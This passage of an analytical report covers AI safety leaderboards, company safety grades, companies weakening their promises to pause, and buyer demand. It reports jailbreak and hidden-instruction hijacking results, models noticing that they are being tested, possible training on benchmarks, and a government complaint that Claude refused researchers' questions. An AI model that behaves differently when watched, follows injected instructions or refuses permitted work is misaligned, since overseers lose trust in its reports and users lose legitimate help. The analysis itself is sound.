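The consortium has also developed a jailbreak test. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes the test's main measure, the Resilience Gap, which is the difference between a model's safety in normal use and under attack. The gap is useful for finding fragile defences but misleading for ranking models. If Aspen scored 95 normally and 80 under attack, its gap would be 15. If Birch scored 60 and 55, its gap would be only 5, although it would be less safe in both cases. The later *MLCommons Jailbreak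 Benchmark v1.0* (2026) also breaks results down by system, kind of attack and hazard.

### Whether safety scores only measure capability

Models may score higher on a safety benchmark simply because they have become more capable. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues found that this was true of many safety benchmarks and warned that developers could present gains in capability as progress on safety. Developers competing on such a benchmark would in effect be competing on capability.

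Later tests of resistance to attack show a much weaker connection with capability. Davies reports that capability scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also reports a weak relationship in a public contest hosted by Gray Swan. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the more capable models in the contest, was the easiest to hijack.

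The weak correlation with capability is encouraging for anyone who wants these tests to start a race on safety, because developers cannot rely on general progress to improve their scores. Davies attributes the gains to engineering investment. The correlation does not prove that, but it fits FAR.AI's finding that the strongest models had layered defences that their developers had been improving for more than a year.

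The evidence on cheating is less clear. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took the top seven places on Gray Swan's test, and both companies also make some of the most capable models. More capable models may cheat less because they can finish the job honestly. They may also be better at noticing that they are being tested. Chan told Axios that models increasingly learn when someone is evaluating them, which makes it hard to know how they would behave otherwise.

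Easy safety tests can also become saturated, which means that they no longer separate strong models well. Stanford AIMS lists two such tests as saturated. *SimpleSafetyTests* covers 100 blunt requests about severe harms and has results for 81 models. *XSTest* checks whether models refuse harmless requests that only sound dangerous. The models may have improved, or they may have learned the tests. Cisco's chief AI scientist, Amin Karbasi, told Axios that if everyone scores 95%, companies may be training on the benchmark.

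### Whether poor scorers catch up

On capability leaderboards, developers that were further behind usually improved more at their next release. Evidence of a similar pattern on safety is scarce. The longest series of scores comes from Scale AI's *Fortress*, which tests whether models help with weapons, terrorism and crime. Its risk score measures how much potentially harmful information a model provides, so a lower score is safer. The test also includes 500 harmless requests on similar topics.

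| Model and successor | Risk score | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then 3.7 Sonnet | 13.0, then 38.0 | 21.1%, then 4.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then Sonnet 4 | 38.0, then 24.4 | 4.5%, then 5.0% |
| OpenAI o1, then o3 | 19.4, then 16.0 | 5.1%, then 7.4% |
| GPT-4o, then GPT-4.1 | 47.2, then 53.0 | 1.7%, then 2.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, then 2.5 Pro (March) | 53.9, then 54.9 | 3.2%, then 1.4% |
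| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March), then June version | 54.9, then 61.7 | 1.4%, then 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, then Llama 4 Maverick | 20.6, then 40.1 | 6.0%, then 5.0% |

The weakest models, GPT-4o and both earlier Gemini models, started with risk scores above 40, and none of their successors did better. The change from Gemini 1.5 Pro to 2.5 Pro is well within the margin of error of about 3 points for each score. The successors to two of the safer models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, were much riskier.

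Anthropic's 3.7 Sonnet refused far fewer harmless requests than 3.5 Sonnet, which shows a possible trade-off between lowering the risk score and avoiding needless refusals. But a lower risk score does not always require more refusals. When allowed to reason before answering, Claude 4 Opus had a risk score of 24.8 and refused only 1.9% of harmless requests, about the same share as the Gemini 2.5 models.

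These models came out before Scale AI published its ranking, or at about the same time, so developers could hardly have been responding to it. Newer models have lower risk scores. Meta's Muse Spark scored 20.2, about half the score of Llama 4 Maverick, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.5, compared with 27.6 for Opus 4. Meta started further behind on this test and improved more.

That comparison has three weaknesses. Meta, the company whose improvement stands out, bought about half of the rater, Scale AI, in 2025. The risk score doesn't show whether Muse Spark improved by refusing more harmless requests. Two developers are also too few to establish a pattern.

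FAR.AI's results cover two successive models from one weak developer, xAI. The expert-designed attacks found ten universal biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3, and the random attacks found more universal jailbreaks overall on the newer model. xAI seems to have fixed one hazard rather than caught up generally, and it did so before FAR.AI published its ranking, so the ranking cannot have prompted the fix. Anthropic and OpenAI had no room to improve on this measure, because Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two strongest models, already had no universal jailbreaks.

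Google is the best candidate for a developer that fell behind on resisting hidden instructions and then recovered. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. The attempts succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the worst result, and 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, the best. By December 2026 Google had the two best scores on Gray Swan's tracker.

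The change in rank is striking, but the contest figures are success rates per attempt, while the tracker counts whether any of up to 15 attacks succeeds. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance, an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts about 74% of the time. Google's improvement might therefore be even larger than a fall from 8.5% to 2.3% suggests. However, the attacks also changed, and in some scenarios the contest counted a hijack only if the agent's reply gave the user no sign of it.

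A single contest can yield very different success rates depending on whether they are calculated per attempt or per submission. Participants could try an attack several times before submitting it for judging. Dividing the 8,648 successes by all attempts gives 3.2%, while dividing them by the 67,634 submissions gives 12.8%. The Decoder reported an average success rate of 12.7% in an earlier Gray Swan contest. A reader who compared that figure with the 3.2% would think models had become much safer, while one who compared it with the 12.8% would see no improvement.

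The contest may also have helped developers directly, because Gray Swan gave participating companies the attacks that had worked on their own models. A company that trained on these attacks might become safer without looking at its rivals' scores, or it might learn to resist only similar attacks. UK AISI and several AI companies sponsored the contest, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta were among those that helped design the scenarios.

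Davies reports one of the largest improvements over time, in which the time UK AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak for some models rose 42-fold within six months, from 10 minutes to 7 hours. Developers cannot easily game this measure by training models on fixed questions, because the testers can keep looking for new attacks. The increase shows that rapid improvement is possible, but not whether the weaker developers improved faster than the leaders.

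Changes in a test can look like changes in the models. F5 Labs reported that three of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models lost between 11 and 18 points from one edition of its ranking to the next. These are open-weight models, and a downloaded copy does not change in a month, so the attacks or the scoring most likely changed. A rater could correct for such changes by retesting the same downloaded models in every edition. If their scores fell by 15 points while Aspen's newest model scored 5 points lower than its previous one had, Aspen would probably have improved.

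No rater has yet published a clean test of whether its scores make developers improve. Such a test would compare similar assessments of the same developers before and after publication, ideally with the scores for some hazards left unpublished as a comparison. FAR.AI plans to test each major new model, so it could soon compare the successors of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with the July results. But it gave the companies an unredacted report before publication, so it would need some new attacks to tell whether they had strengthened their safeguards or only patched them against the old attacks.

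## Company safety grades and what developers did after them

Several rounds of company safety grades now exist, so we can look at what developers did after a poor one. The longest series is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, whose fourth edition came out in July 2026. The institute, an American nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, thinks competition may reward profits over safety. It wants the index to counter this by "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

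### How the institute grades a company

The July 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | What reviewers consider |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | How thoroughly the company and outsiders test its main models for dangerous abilities |
| Current harms | 9 | Scores on safety tests, privacy, watermarks, safety incidents and military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the company's policy identifies risks, sets thresholds and assigns decisions |
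| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure and protection for whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Openness about how models should behave, voluntary commitments, incident reports and lobbying |

The institute's staff collect evidence from public documents, news reports and other raters. They also send each company a questionnaire about matters that companies rarely disclose. Seven outside experts then give letter grades in the domains they know best. They grade against fixed standards, so every company could earn an A. The institute averages the experts' grades in each domain and then averages the six domain grades.

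Reviewers can weight the indicators within a domain as they like. If they weighted them equally, each existential safety indicator would count for 1/24 of the overall score, and each information sharing indicator would count for 1/60.

Shared tests of models count towards the grade mainly in the current harms domain. Most of the other evidence is what companies choose to publish, and the institute has to assume that their official reports are truthful. The institute leaves out some important practices, such as spending to protect models from theft, because companies rarely disclose them.

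Some indicators also reflect the institute's own priorities. One records whether a company answered the questionnaire, and another records whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement that the institute organised. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

### Four editions of grades

The table below uses the institute's own reports because press accounts are inconsistent about the lower ranks. For example, eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*, a story from the news agency AFP, ranks DeepSeek fifth in one paragraph and behind seventh-placed xAI in another. The earlier scores come from Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) and the July and December editions of its *AI Safety Index* (2025). An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

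| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C− (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) |
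| xAI | D− (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |
| Number of indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Number of reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

The number of indicators changed most after the first edition, which had 42, according to the United Nations University. Anthropic's score rose by 0.51 and OpenAI's by 0.78 between the first two editions, but the criteria changed, so it is hard to say how much either company improved.

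The last two editions are easier to compare. The institute kept all 35 indicators from December 2025 and added two, on major safety incidents and military use. Six of the seven reviewers had served before. Even so, replacing one of seven reviewers with someone who marked a full grade lower would reduce the average by 0.14. The scores of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba all changed by less than that. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C because its score fell by only 0.03, and its grade is still C+ on another page of the same report.

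Larger score changes can also be misleading. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and fell back to 0.47 within a year, although the company had no published safety framework at any point. The changes may have had more to do with reviewers' opinions of DeepSeek than with its conduct.

### Meta's rise and Anthropic's plateau

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between December 2025 and July 2026. Its score increased from 1.10 to 1.32, which would have been enough for fourth place even against December's scores. xAI and Z.ai also fell far enough that Meta would have placed fourth in July with its old score.

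Meta's grades rose in four domains and fell in one. Its information sharing grade rose the most, from D− to D+, after it answered the institute's questionnaire, which it had not done for either 2025 edition. Its current harms grade fell from D+ to D−. That domain now included safety incidents, and one reviewer cited a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety.

Meta's improvement is some evidence of a developer catching up, but Meta was the only one of the five companies that scored below 1.2 in December 2025 to improve. Reviewers also noticed that its attitude to the risks of advanced AI had changed after a leadership reshuffle, which would explain the improvement even if Meta was not competing over grades.

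Six companies appear in all four editions. Between the first and the latest, the average score of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind rose from 1.67 to 2.32, while that of Meta, xAI and Z.ai rose from 0.84 to 0.95. The gap between the two groups widened, whereas publishing hygiene scores in Los Angeles narrowed the gap between restaurants. This is vertical differentiation, since the first three companies are well ahead on nearly everything.

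Anthropic, the top-ranked company, scored 2.64, 2.67 and 2.66 in the last three editions, showing almost no change and remaining far below an A. It may see little point in improving when it already comes first and the headlines report who came first. Or reviewers may expect more of companies as models become more dangerous, in which case a flat score could hide real progress. The institute describes its standards as fixed, but a reviewer's idea of what deserves a B can still change.

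One safety practice clearly declined. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic for running the only trials with human participants to assess biological risk from its models. These demanding trials measure how much a model would help people do harm. A year later no company, including Anthropic, had run one on the flagship model that the institute assessed.

### Advice that companies took and advice they ignored

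In each edition since July 2025, the Future of Life Institute has also told companies how to raise their future scores "with relatively modest effort". Checking whether companies followed this advice is more informative than comparing grades, because it depends less on the reviewers' judgement.

| Advice | Given to | By July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a full whistleblowing policy (July 2025) | Anthropic | Had published one |
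| | Google DeepMind, Meta | Had shared some details |
| | xAI | Had not published one |
| Publish a safety framework (July 2025) | Z.ai, DeepSeek | Had not published one |
| Answer the questionnaire (December 2025) | Meta | Answered |
| | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek | Did not answer |
| Make the framework's risk thresholds measurable (December 2025) | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Received much the same advice again |
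| Reduce lobbying against state safety laws (December 2025) | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Reviewers still found both fairly hostile to safety rules |

The advice that companies followed was mostly easy to carry out. Writing down a whistleblowing policy takes little effort, but a company that sets a measurable threshold might one day have to hold back a product because of it.

Whistleblowing policies are the clearest case of one developer matching another on something the Future of Life Institute graded. In July 2025 the institute told four companies to match OpenAI, then the only one with a public policy. By December, according to the institute, Anthropic had shared more details and promised to publish its policy soon, and it did so within the next seven months. But OpenAI had published its own policy only after a scandal, when journalists revealed that it contained very restrictive non-disparagement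 clauses. Anthropic may also have been preparing for California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026 and protects whistleblowers.

A company could raise its score by publishing a good whistleblowing policy while still punishing employees who speak up. The institute tries to prevent this by assessing each company's track record separately. Reviewers thought Meta's policy was reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. They also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba had not lived up to their policies.

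### Companies that did not answer

Three of the seven companies answered the questionnaire for the July 2025 edition, five of eight for December 2025, and five of nine for July 2026. Anthropic and Google DeepMind started answering in December 2025, and Meta in July 2026. xAI answered for both 2025 editions but not for July 2026. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer for any of these editions that graded them.

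A company that does not answer a rater's questions may not care about its grade, or it may care but expect honest answers to lower it. A rater could learn more by asking for a single document that every company must have, because a company could less easily blame lack of time for not sending it.

Not answering the questions can lower a company's score. Nearly half of them concern whistleblowing, which makes up most of the governance domain. In the edition whose questions xAI did not answer, its governance grade fell from D to F and its information sharing grade fell from C to D. Some of this decline may therefore reflect missing evidence, but not all of it does, because reviewers also criticised what xAI had published. They found "gaping holes" in its testing, including a lack of data on whether its models could carry out AI research.

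Mistral, a French developer that releases open-weight models, came last in its first appearance in the index. The company told AFP that the index's framework did not suit its approach to developing models, eNCA reports. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, told AFP that his staff had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the questionnaire.

Mistral's objection is partly valid. One indicator measures whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very difficult to prevent once anyone can download the model. But a company with open-weight models can still test them before release, publish a safety framework and protect whistleblowers. Z.ai and Alibaba also release open-weight models, and each scored more than twice as high as Mistral. At an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Mistral had promised to publish a safety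 framework.

Mistral's grades also don't suggest a niche within safety. A company that specialised in one kind of safety would probably have at least one good grade, but Mistral received five Fs and a D−. It may well have a niche outside safety, such as serving customers who want to run models on their own computers or prefer a European supplier, but its grades don't show whether it does.

### How safety frameworks spread

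Five of the nine companies had published a safety framework by July 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs first, followed by Meta and xAI. The institute's grades for frameworks have risen more than its grades in any other domain.

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | C | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | D− | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D− | D+ | C+ | C |
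| Meta | F | D+ | D+ | C− |
| xAI | F | D+ | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | F | F | D− | D− |

Meta and xAI both received an F for frameworks in December 2024, and both published a framework the following February, though xAI's was a draft. A deadline explains this timing much better than the grade does. Both companies had promised in Seoul to publish a framework by the next summit, which took place in Paris that same February.

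The promise alone does not explain why Meta met the deadline, because Mistral and Zhipu made the same promise and missed it. A grade could have helped slightly by making it more embarrassing for Meta to miss the deadline too. Regulation probably prompted the later revisions. The institute notes that companies published fuller frameworks as the compliance dates for American state laws and the European Union's AI Act approached.

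### Weaker promises to pause

According to the institute's reviewers, four leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) weakened their promises to stop if a model became too dangerous, even as their frameworks became longer.

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, whatever its competitors did. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, the company would consider pausing if it had a significant lead, but would not stop if a competitor was close behind. Anthropic's stated reason is that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do useful safety research.

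Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind has argued that its measures will protect society only if other developers adopt similar ones.

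This reasoning is fairly convincing for misuse, since an attacker can choose the model with the weakest safeguards, and that model would stay on sale if another company paused. It is less convincing for a system that might escape its developer's control, because a pause removes the danger posed by at least one company, and a pause by the leading company may also slow the rest of the field.

Under the new promises, what each developer must do also depends on what its rivals do. Suppose a six-month pause would cost Aspen $50 million if Birch paused too, but $200 million if Birch carried on and took its customers. Aspen can avoid the larger loss by promising to pause only if Birch does, rather than regardless, but if Birch makes the same promise, neither has to pause first. One of the institute's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and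 the institute warns in its report of a collective race to the bottom.

Anthropic's new rule follows the same pattern as the result in *Racing to the Precipice*, where the leading team takes more care when its lead is larger. In the model, the team does this out of self-interest. A binding promise was meant to make the company take more care than self-interest would.

Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have since said they would support a pause or slowdown. According to the Future of Life Institute, these offers depend on many companies in several countries stopping at once under identical terms that others can verify. The offers do not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

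The change barely affected the grades. Although reviewers condemned Anthropic's retreat, its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B− in the same edition, because they also found its framework the most detailed and gave it credit for outside reviews. A company that cared only about its grade would conclude that it could weaken its most demanding promise as long as it improved the rest of the document. OpenAI's grade stayed the same and Google DeepMind's fell slightly.

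The same four companies also followed one another in dropping their bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic kept some limits, however, and lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model. This refusal is better evidence of commitment than a written policy because it cost the company money.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put a durable alternative in place. That conclusion is reasonable for the promises to pause, but companies were also adding tests and outside reviews during the same period.

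### A commitment that a rival matched

In September 2026, in the first of his essays on pacing the frontier, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would match the commitment.

This fits the definition of a race on safety better than anything in the index, because one developer acted and a rival promised to do the same in response. No one had published a new score, so this kind of response does not require a common benchmark. The index may have helped a little by criticising companies in July because almost none had an independent review of their safety tests, but the two companies could see each other's promises without a grade.

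OpenAI may not have gone as far as Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's new evaluators as "somewhat embedded" in *AI #195*, and in *AI #197* he says the company is allowing "at least some form" of them. Evaluators' usefulness depends partly on how much access they have, who pays them and whether they can publish without permission. Without a common definition of "embedded", two companies can claim to match each other while doing different things.

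A promise to match a competitor is also weaker than an attempt to do better. If OpenAI copies each step Anthropic takes, Anthropic gains no lasting advantage over it and may have less commercial reason to take the next one. That would matter less if Amodei wanted to spread the practice, as he says he did.

Regulation may soon make the pledge less voluntary. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the White House has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor who visits once a year differs from an evaluator who works in the company's offices, but companies that expected such a rule had a reason to promise something similar first.

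### A rating scale that developers write together

Developers can also cooperate on a common criterion. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, drafted a scale that its members could all use to rate how serious a jailbreak is.

A shared scale helps companies coordinate. If Aspen finds an attack that might also work on Birch's model, it can use the scale to say how urgent the problem is without a long argument about terms. Both companies can then fix the worst attacks first without having to reveal which of them is safer.

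A fair comparison of two companies' models requires someone to try the same attacks on both for the same length of time and publish the results by name. Suppose Aspen spends 1,000 hours looking for severe jailbreaks in its own model and finds ten, while Birch spends 100 hours on its own and finds two. Birch's total is lower, although its testers found severe jailbreaks twice as fast. Ranking the companies by these totals would reward Birch for searching less.

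An independent rater such as FAR.AI could use the Forum's scale to report the severity of the jailbreaks it finds as well as their number. The scale would then become part of a shared safety benchmark, even if it was intended only as a common vocabulary.

Developers have a role in writing the jailbreak scale, and a company can look safer if the scale puts the attacks its models are prone to in a lower category. Outside scrutiny seems to have made the timber industry's label stricter. The jailbreak scale will probably be more useful for comparison if outsiders can propose changes to the draft and test whether different people give the same attack the same rating.

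### Separating the grades from everything else

Every change in conduct described here has at least one plausible cause besides the grades. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that they blame on chatbots, which gives both companies a strong reason to improve their safeguards. Google's employees have protested against its military contracts. In June 2026 the American government suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 model on national security grounds within days of its release.

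California, New York and Illinois have also passed rules for developers of advanced AI. In Congress, Hashim and colleagues count three serious bills that would create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models. A company that expects one of these bills to pass might publish a framework or hire an auditor now, regardless of the grade it received last year.

These pressures also differ between companies. Anthropic recruits people who care about safety, while Z.ai and DeepSeek answer to Chinese regulators who rely less on voluntary promises. Comparing companies with good and bad grades would therefore mix the effect of the grades with the effects of the companies' other differences.

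The institute could test whether its advice changes what companies do by drawing up 40 possible improvements of similar difficulty and recommending 20 of them, chosen at random. If companies then made eight of the recommended improvements and five of the others, the advice would probably account for about three of the eight. The result would be uncertain with only nine companies, but laws and incidents should affect both sets of improvements about equally. The companies should not see the full list, or they might work on all 40.

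The institute could check whether grades reflect conduct by asking the same reviewers to assess old and new evidence together, without telling them which edition each file came from. Any difference in their grades would then be less likely to come from changes in the panel or its expectations.

The two indicators that the institute added in July 2026, on safety incidents and military work, also allow a partial test without an experiment. A researcher could assess how companies handled both in earlier years and check whether their handling improved faster after the institute began grading it. The researcher would also need to compare similar practices that the index still leaves out. One might be protecting models against theft, if companies were willing to describe it to an outsider in confidence.

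## Evidence on whether buyers choose AI on safety

Company grades cannot separate the effect of buyers' choices from other pressures on developers. Researchers can study those choices more directly by giving people several products to choose from or by looking at what companies and governments buy.

Buyers' interest in safety should depend on who is hurt when a model fails. Leaked data, unreliable agents and hijacked agents hurt the customer. Suppose a bank expects six hijackings a year with agents from one developer, Aspen, and two with agents from another, Birch, and each hijacking costs the bank $50,000. Birch's agents would then be worth an extra $200,000 a year to the bank.

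When an AI helps someone with a weapon, most of the harm falls on people other than the customer. Suppose Aspen's misuse safeguards prevent $10,000 of expected harm per customer each year, and that harm would have been spread evenly over 100 million people. Each customer's own share of the benefit is a hundredth of a cent. Some customers care about strangers or fear bad publicity, but most have little commercial reason to pay for protecting other people. The safeguards may also refuse some of their requests or reduce their privacy.

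### What consumers say they would pay

Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Zou works at the company Profound. Each person chose six times between two imaginary subscription plans, and could take neither. The plans varied at random in price and in how they treated the user's conversations.

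Each extra dollar a month lowered the chance that someone chose a plan by about one percentage point, while a promise that no human would review conversations raised that chance by 11.6 points. That makes the promise worth about $11 a month.

| Promise | All tasks | Non-sensitive tasks | Highly sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | About the same | About the same |
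| No training on conversations | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 |

All three promises benefit the buyer. The most valuable one could make it harder to protect other people, because it limits human review, which is one way to investigate suspected misuse.

The plans were hypothetical, and people may be less willing to spend real money. More than 80% of Zou's respondents worried about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Ignorance may explain part of the gap, since about 60% did not know whether their assistant trained on what they typed. Those who did know used more privacy tools, such as temporary chats. A published privacy score might therefore change some choices, although people who look up a company's policy may already be more careful about privacy.

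*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) reports an experiment with real stakes in a simulated online shop. The 610 participants said how much they would pay for a label that perfectly revealed whether future AI systems had data security problems, and on average they offered more than the theoretical optimum. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to publish scores for harms to the buyer, although no real rater can offer a perfect label.

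Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, ran a choice experiment on 11 ethical principles for AI in medicine, finance and education, with 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Participants cared most about privacy, fairness and transparency, and relatively little about sustainability and solidarity. The largest group, 47% of participants, had no particular preference except for responsibility.

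These results roughly fit the distinction between harm to buyers and harm to others. Sustainability and solidarity mostly benefit other people. Fairness does too, but a patient or borrower may also fear being treated unfairly. The principle of avoiding harm does not help test the distinction, because it covers both the user's security and the protection of everyone else.

Worry alone does not seem to stop people from using chatbots. F-Secure surveyed 1,500 people in the United States and Britain for *AI chatbots* (2026) and found that 83.9% of active users had at least two concerns about chatbots and still used them every week. F-Secure sells security software, so it has an interest in finding worried customers, but less in finding that they keep using chatbots anyway.

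### Trust and sales

Claude ranked first for trust in Zou's survey. Among people who ranked both assistants in a pair, 59% put Claude above ChatGPT and 66% put it above Gemini. But only 7% of users had Claude as their main assistant, compared with 58% for ChatGPT and 25% for Gemini.

Trust may still help a developer charge for its product. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people who trusted AI more had about 1.5 times the odds of being willing to pay a monthly fee for an AI agent, though trust did not predict how much they would pay. But the study measured trust in AI generally, so it does not show that a more trusted developer would win customers from a less trusted one.

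Sales figures at first seem to support the view that buyers choose AI on safety. Anthropic, which has the best grades from the Future of Life Institute, took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI*, more than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each in the year to September, up from more than 950 the year before.

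A better explanation is that Claude is good at coding. In Zou's survey, it was the main assistant for 33% of coding tasks, nearly five times its overall share. Anthropic's accounts don't show whether a company wanted the best coding model or the safest one.

### An experiment on harm to strangers

None of these studies separately estimates how much buyers would pay for a model that is less likely to help somebody else build a weapon. Such an estimate is the most important missing evidence, because it would test the weakest step in the argument that buyers' choices make developers compete on safety.

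*PRISM-X* (2026) gave participants a reason to answer honestly. They bid for weekly subscriptions to four AI assistants, and the researchers picked one assistant at random. Anyone who had bid at least the cost of providing it could buy it at that cost. Participants therefore did best by bidding what each assistant was worth to them. If the cost was £3, someone who valued the assistant at £5 but bid £2 would miss a bargain, and someone who valued it at £2 but bid £4 would pay £3 for it.

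A researcher could use the same method with assistants that differ in price, injection score, misuse score and the share of harmless requests they refuse. If people bid £2 more for ten extra points on injection but nothing for ten extra points on misuse, demand would give developers an incentive to reduce only the injection risk.

Business customers would have to be studied separately. A marketplace such as OpenRouter could show safety scores to half of its customers, chosen at random, and compare what the two halves then buy. That would measure purchases rather than intentions, though it would miss large companies that negotiate contracts privately.

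### A safeguard that business customers resisted

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it began keeping prompts and replies for at least 30 days to look for misuse. Some customers had zero data retention agreements, under which the developer keeps nothing. The new rule overrode those agreements, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*.

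This kind of monitoring mainly protects potential victims of misuse. For a hospital or a bank, it creates a risk because another company now holds its confidential data. Mentat's *Zero, with an asterisk* (2026) reports that the next day Microsoft told its own employees not to use Fable 5 for work. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, guessed on an earnings call that Anthropic would change its position because "they'll see it in the revenue", according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*.

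Anthropic's growth slowed that summer. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz mentions data retention as one reason, along with several unpopular models and a strong new model from OpenAI. Nobody can tell from the overall figure how much business Anthropic lost because of the retention rule.

In September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would store the monitoring data in cloud systems that the customer controls. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a way to monitor for misuse without keeping customers' data. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes Anthropic's change as a response to pressure from business customers. The headline slightly overstates the change, since Anthropic planned to phase in the new system from the autumn and the standard rules applied until then.

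The episode fits the prediction that buyers will protect themselves before they protect strangers. But both developers kept monitoring and began competing to make it less of a burden for customers, which may be the most that buyers' demand can do to reduce misuse. Someone outside the companies would still need to check that the new monitoring systems catch as much misuse as the old ones.

### Military customers

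Some customers regard restrictions on how they use an AI product as a fault. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told it to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion, says that Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security work but still banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 26 February Anthropic refused to drop those two bans.

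Anthropic's contract was worth up to $200 million, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. That is little more than 1% of the company's revenue for the first half of 2026. But in March the Pentagon also declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which threatened its sales to every company that does military work. Anthropic later warned investors that it might suffer "material revenue losses", as Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports.

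Anthropic challenged two Pentagon designations of the company as a supply chain risk under two laws, winning one case and losing the other. In August Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. She added that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. In September an appeals court upheld the other designation by two to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges said the issue was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November.

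Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's account of the appeals court's reasoning, says the evidence included an occasion when Claude would not answer researchers' questions at one agency. The Pentagon feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. It sees a model that refuses as unreliable, so its demand for reliability becomes a demand for fewer restrictions.

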